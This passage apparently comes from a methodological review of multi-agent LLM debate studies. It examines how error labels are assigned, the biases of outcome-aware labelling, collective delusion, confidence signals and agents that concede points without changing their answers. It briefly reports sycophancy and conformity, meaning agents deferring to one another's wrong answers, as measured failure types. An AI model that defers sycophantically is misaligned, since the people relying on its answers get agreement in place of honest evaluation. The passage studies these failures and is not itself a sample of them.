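Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups make as many mistakes as failed ones but recover from them. That may be right, but they used different prompts to label the two sets of debates. They told the labelling model to explain the failure in failed debates, but for successful debates they asked it to identify any errors and did not reveal the outcome. Communication errors appeared almost twice as common in the successful debates, which they attribute mainly to the difference in prompts. They advise readers to trust only large gaps between the two sets. The equal measured rates of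 reasoning errors are therefore weak evidence that the true rates are equal.

A second set of labels also casts doubt on one of the large gaps, the one for premature consensus. For another experiment, a model labelled 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. These formed 152 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. If premature consensus were 3.5 times as common in incorrect debates, about 104 of the 134 should have been incorrect. Either knowledge of the outcome influenced the original labels, or hard questions produce both early agreement and wrong answers. Two labelling runs also agreed only moderately on premature consensus, with a kappa of 0.62.

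Nobody has run the same check on persistent wrong framing, whose ratio is larger. This label is especially vulnerable to bias from knowing the outcome, because the labeller has to decide which interpretation was wrong. To a labeller who knows the group's answer was right, sticking to an interpretation looks like good judgement.

The study also tracked which errors remained in the last round. Agents corrected misreadings of the question and unsupported assumptions more easily than wrong framings, premature consensus or drifting answers. This is plausible, since an agent that takes "day" to mean "year" can correct itself once another agent defines the word. But some of the difference comes from how the labels are defined. A misreading that survives a correction can be labeled a persistent wrong framing instead, so the cases still labeled "misreading" are the ones that were easier to fix.

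### How far to trust these labels

Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, first in their own words and then with the taxonomy. The taxonomy covered 93.4% of the errors they had first described. Measured against the labels the annotators agreed on, the automatic labels had a micro-F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. Micro-F1 pools all labels before calculating F1, so common labels count most.

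Those scores are good, but the baseline is high. If the human labels are about as common as the automatic ones, a program that gave every failed debate the same five broad categories would score about 0.77. The test also included only failed debates, so it didn't check the labels on the successful debates they are compared with.

The automatic system summarised each debate on a card with supporting evidence, then assigned labels in several steps. When Pitre and colleagues instead gave models a whole debate and asked for labels directly, the results were uneven and often poor, especially for the more detailed labels. The models could sometimes recognise a broad consensus failure, but they struggled to tell whether a later message had corrected an earlier mistake. A single labelling prompt is therefore unlikely to reach scores like 0.91 and 0.84.

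Even accurate labels can give misleading counts when categories overlap. The taxonomy's "sycophancy" type, for agents that defer to others instead of evaluating a claim, appears in one of the 3,211 debates. A similar type, for agents that agree because others agree, appears in 1,053. Someone who looked only at the sycophancy count would conclude that agents almost never defer to one another.

### One hundred failures sorted by hand

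Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, used people instead of a model to assign causes. They compared several debate methods on 13 datasets, with an automated judge called xVerify marking the answers, and then examined 100 failures. They assigned each failure to one of four categories:

- collective delusion, in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions (65%)
- selection failure, in which a correct answer appears but the final selection misses it (17%)
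- incorrect conformity, in which a correct agent gives way to the others
- context degradation, in which the discussion becomes repetitive or loses its format

The last two account for the remaining 18%. With only 100 cases, the true share of collective delusion could be from about 55% to 74%. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the annotators agreed.

The marks alone are enough to identify a selection failure or to show that an agent switched away from a correct answer. Collective delusion, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes, is harder to establish. If three agents wrongly answer Mercury and then praise one another's reasoning, they seem to be reinforcing the mistake, but all three might have repeated it without reading the others' answers.

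The figures from Pitre and colleagues suggest that this is common. In roughly two thirds of their debates that ended with a wrong answer, no agent had started with a recorded correct one. This is close to the 65% for collective delusion, though the two studies used different debates and the match may be a coincidence. For such failures, a better model or more evidence may help more than changing how agents talk to one another.

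### Confidence and the quality of reasoning

Marks on answers don't show whether the reasoning was good. Keramati and colleagues compared a judge's scores for reasoning with the agent's confidence, measured from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. So far they have results only for essay scoring, where one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a score range, another criticised its argument, and GPT-5-mini judged both.

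| Relation between confidence and judged reasoning | Agent that argues for a score | Agent that criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the judge's scores | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for severe failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

AUROC is the probability that a confidence measure ranks a randomly chosen response with a severe failure, such as invented evidence, as more suspect than a randomly chosen response without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence was thus a fair warning sign for the first agent but a poor one for the critic. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many confidence measures and reported the strongest. They did not compare the judge with human graders, and they have not reported whether either signal predicts a correct final answer.

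The confidence that agents state in words can become a less useful sign of correctness during a debate. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, average stated confidence rose from about 88 to 93 out of 100 when the final answer was right, and from about 79 to 89 when it was wrong. The gap therefore shrank from about 9 points to about 4, so a system that weights answers by confidence would do better to use the confidence stated in the first round.

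### Agreement in words and changes of answer

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied groups of two or three models on 50 opinion questions from international surveys. After writing each message, the agent recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose. Each message came with a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction.

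Agents expressed strong agreement with 71 to 96% of messages under friendly instructions and 10 to 19% under hostile ones. But they switched options in only 4 to 5% of turns, and their last option matched their first in 92 to 97% of comparisons.

An agent can concede points in a debate without changing its answer. In one exchange, two agents rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged two of the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. The other conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. A labeller looking for conformity could easily mistake the concession for a change of position.

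Forcing agents to disagree made little difference to their answers. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other, the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share of agents that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Agents switched more often when they strongly agreed with an objection to their own view. There were few such cases, but in them agents switched 55 to 100% of the time, depending on the group.

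These results are consistent with the much higher rates of change in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* because that study selected questions on which agents disagreed, while Qian included debates whose members started with the same option and had little reason to change their answers. Opinion questions have no reference answer, so Qian's results can't show whether keeping an answer was a success or a failure. They do show that studies should record each agent's answer directly instead of inferring it from the tone of the discussion.

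### Which conclusions need error labels

Several of the findings above need only marks, and others depend on labels for individual errors or for interaction failures.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agents lose more correct answers than they recover | Marks for every agent in both rounds |
| A correct minority fails to persuade the group | Marks for every first answer and the final answer |
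| Retrieval reduces failures | Marks for final answers under matched conditions |
| Agents repair misreadings more easily than other errors | Labels for individual errors in every round |
| Reasoning errors are as common in successful debates as in failed ones | Labels for individual errors, assigned in the same way to both |
| Groups fail because they agree too early or ignore corrections | Labels for interaction failures, assigned without knowledge of the outcome |
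| Agents disagree in words but keep their answers | Recorded answers, and labels for agreement in the text |

Errors by the judge create false losses and false recoveries, which can distort even the findings that need only marks. If a label is meant to identify interaction as the cause of a failure, it also needs a comparison without interaction. For agent C, which changed its answer from Jupiter to Mercury, the comparison would be to ask it to reconsider several times without the other agents' messages. If it often drops Jupiter anyway, its peers may not be responsible.

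Neither kind of label yet distinguishes between knowledge gaps, misreadings and overgeneralisation in debates. Pitre and colleagues' taxonomy has a type for misread questions, which appears in 11% of failed debates, but none for the other two. The closest type to a knowledge gap is "unsupported assumption or guessing", which appears in 24%, but it also covers agents that know a fact and fail to check it.

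How often agents change their answers, and whether the changes help, depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, when agents reconsidered their answers alone on the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of them and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Most of the evidence on lost answers comes from older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates may not apply to current models.

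Accuracy also depends on the form of the debate. The table gives average accuracy on seven text datasets in M3MAD-Bench. The collaborative debate follows Du and colleagues' procedure, while the adversarial one assigns two agents opposing sides.

| Model | Single answer | Vote over five answers | Collaborative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
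| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Collaborative debate scored higher than a single answer with all four models, but it beat a simple vote by at most 1.3 points, and with InternLM3 it scored slightly lower than the vote. Adversarial debate scored lower than a single answer with every model, by 13 points with Llama and by less than two with Qwen2.5 14B.
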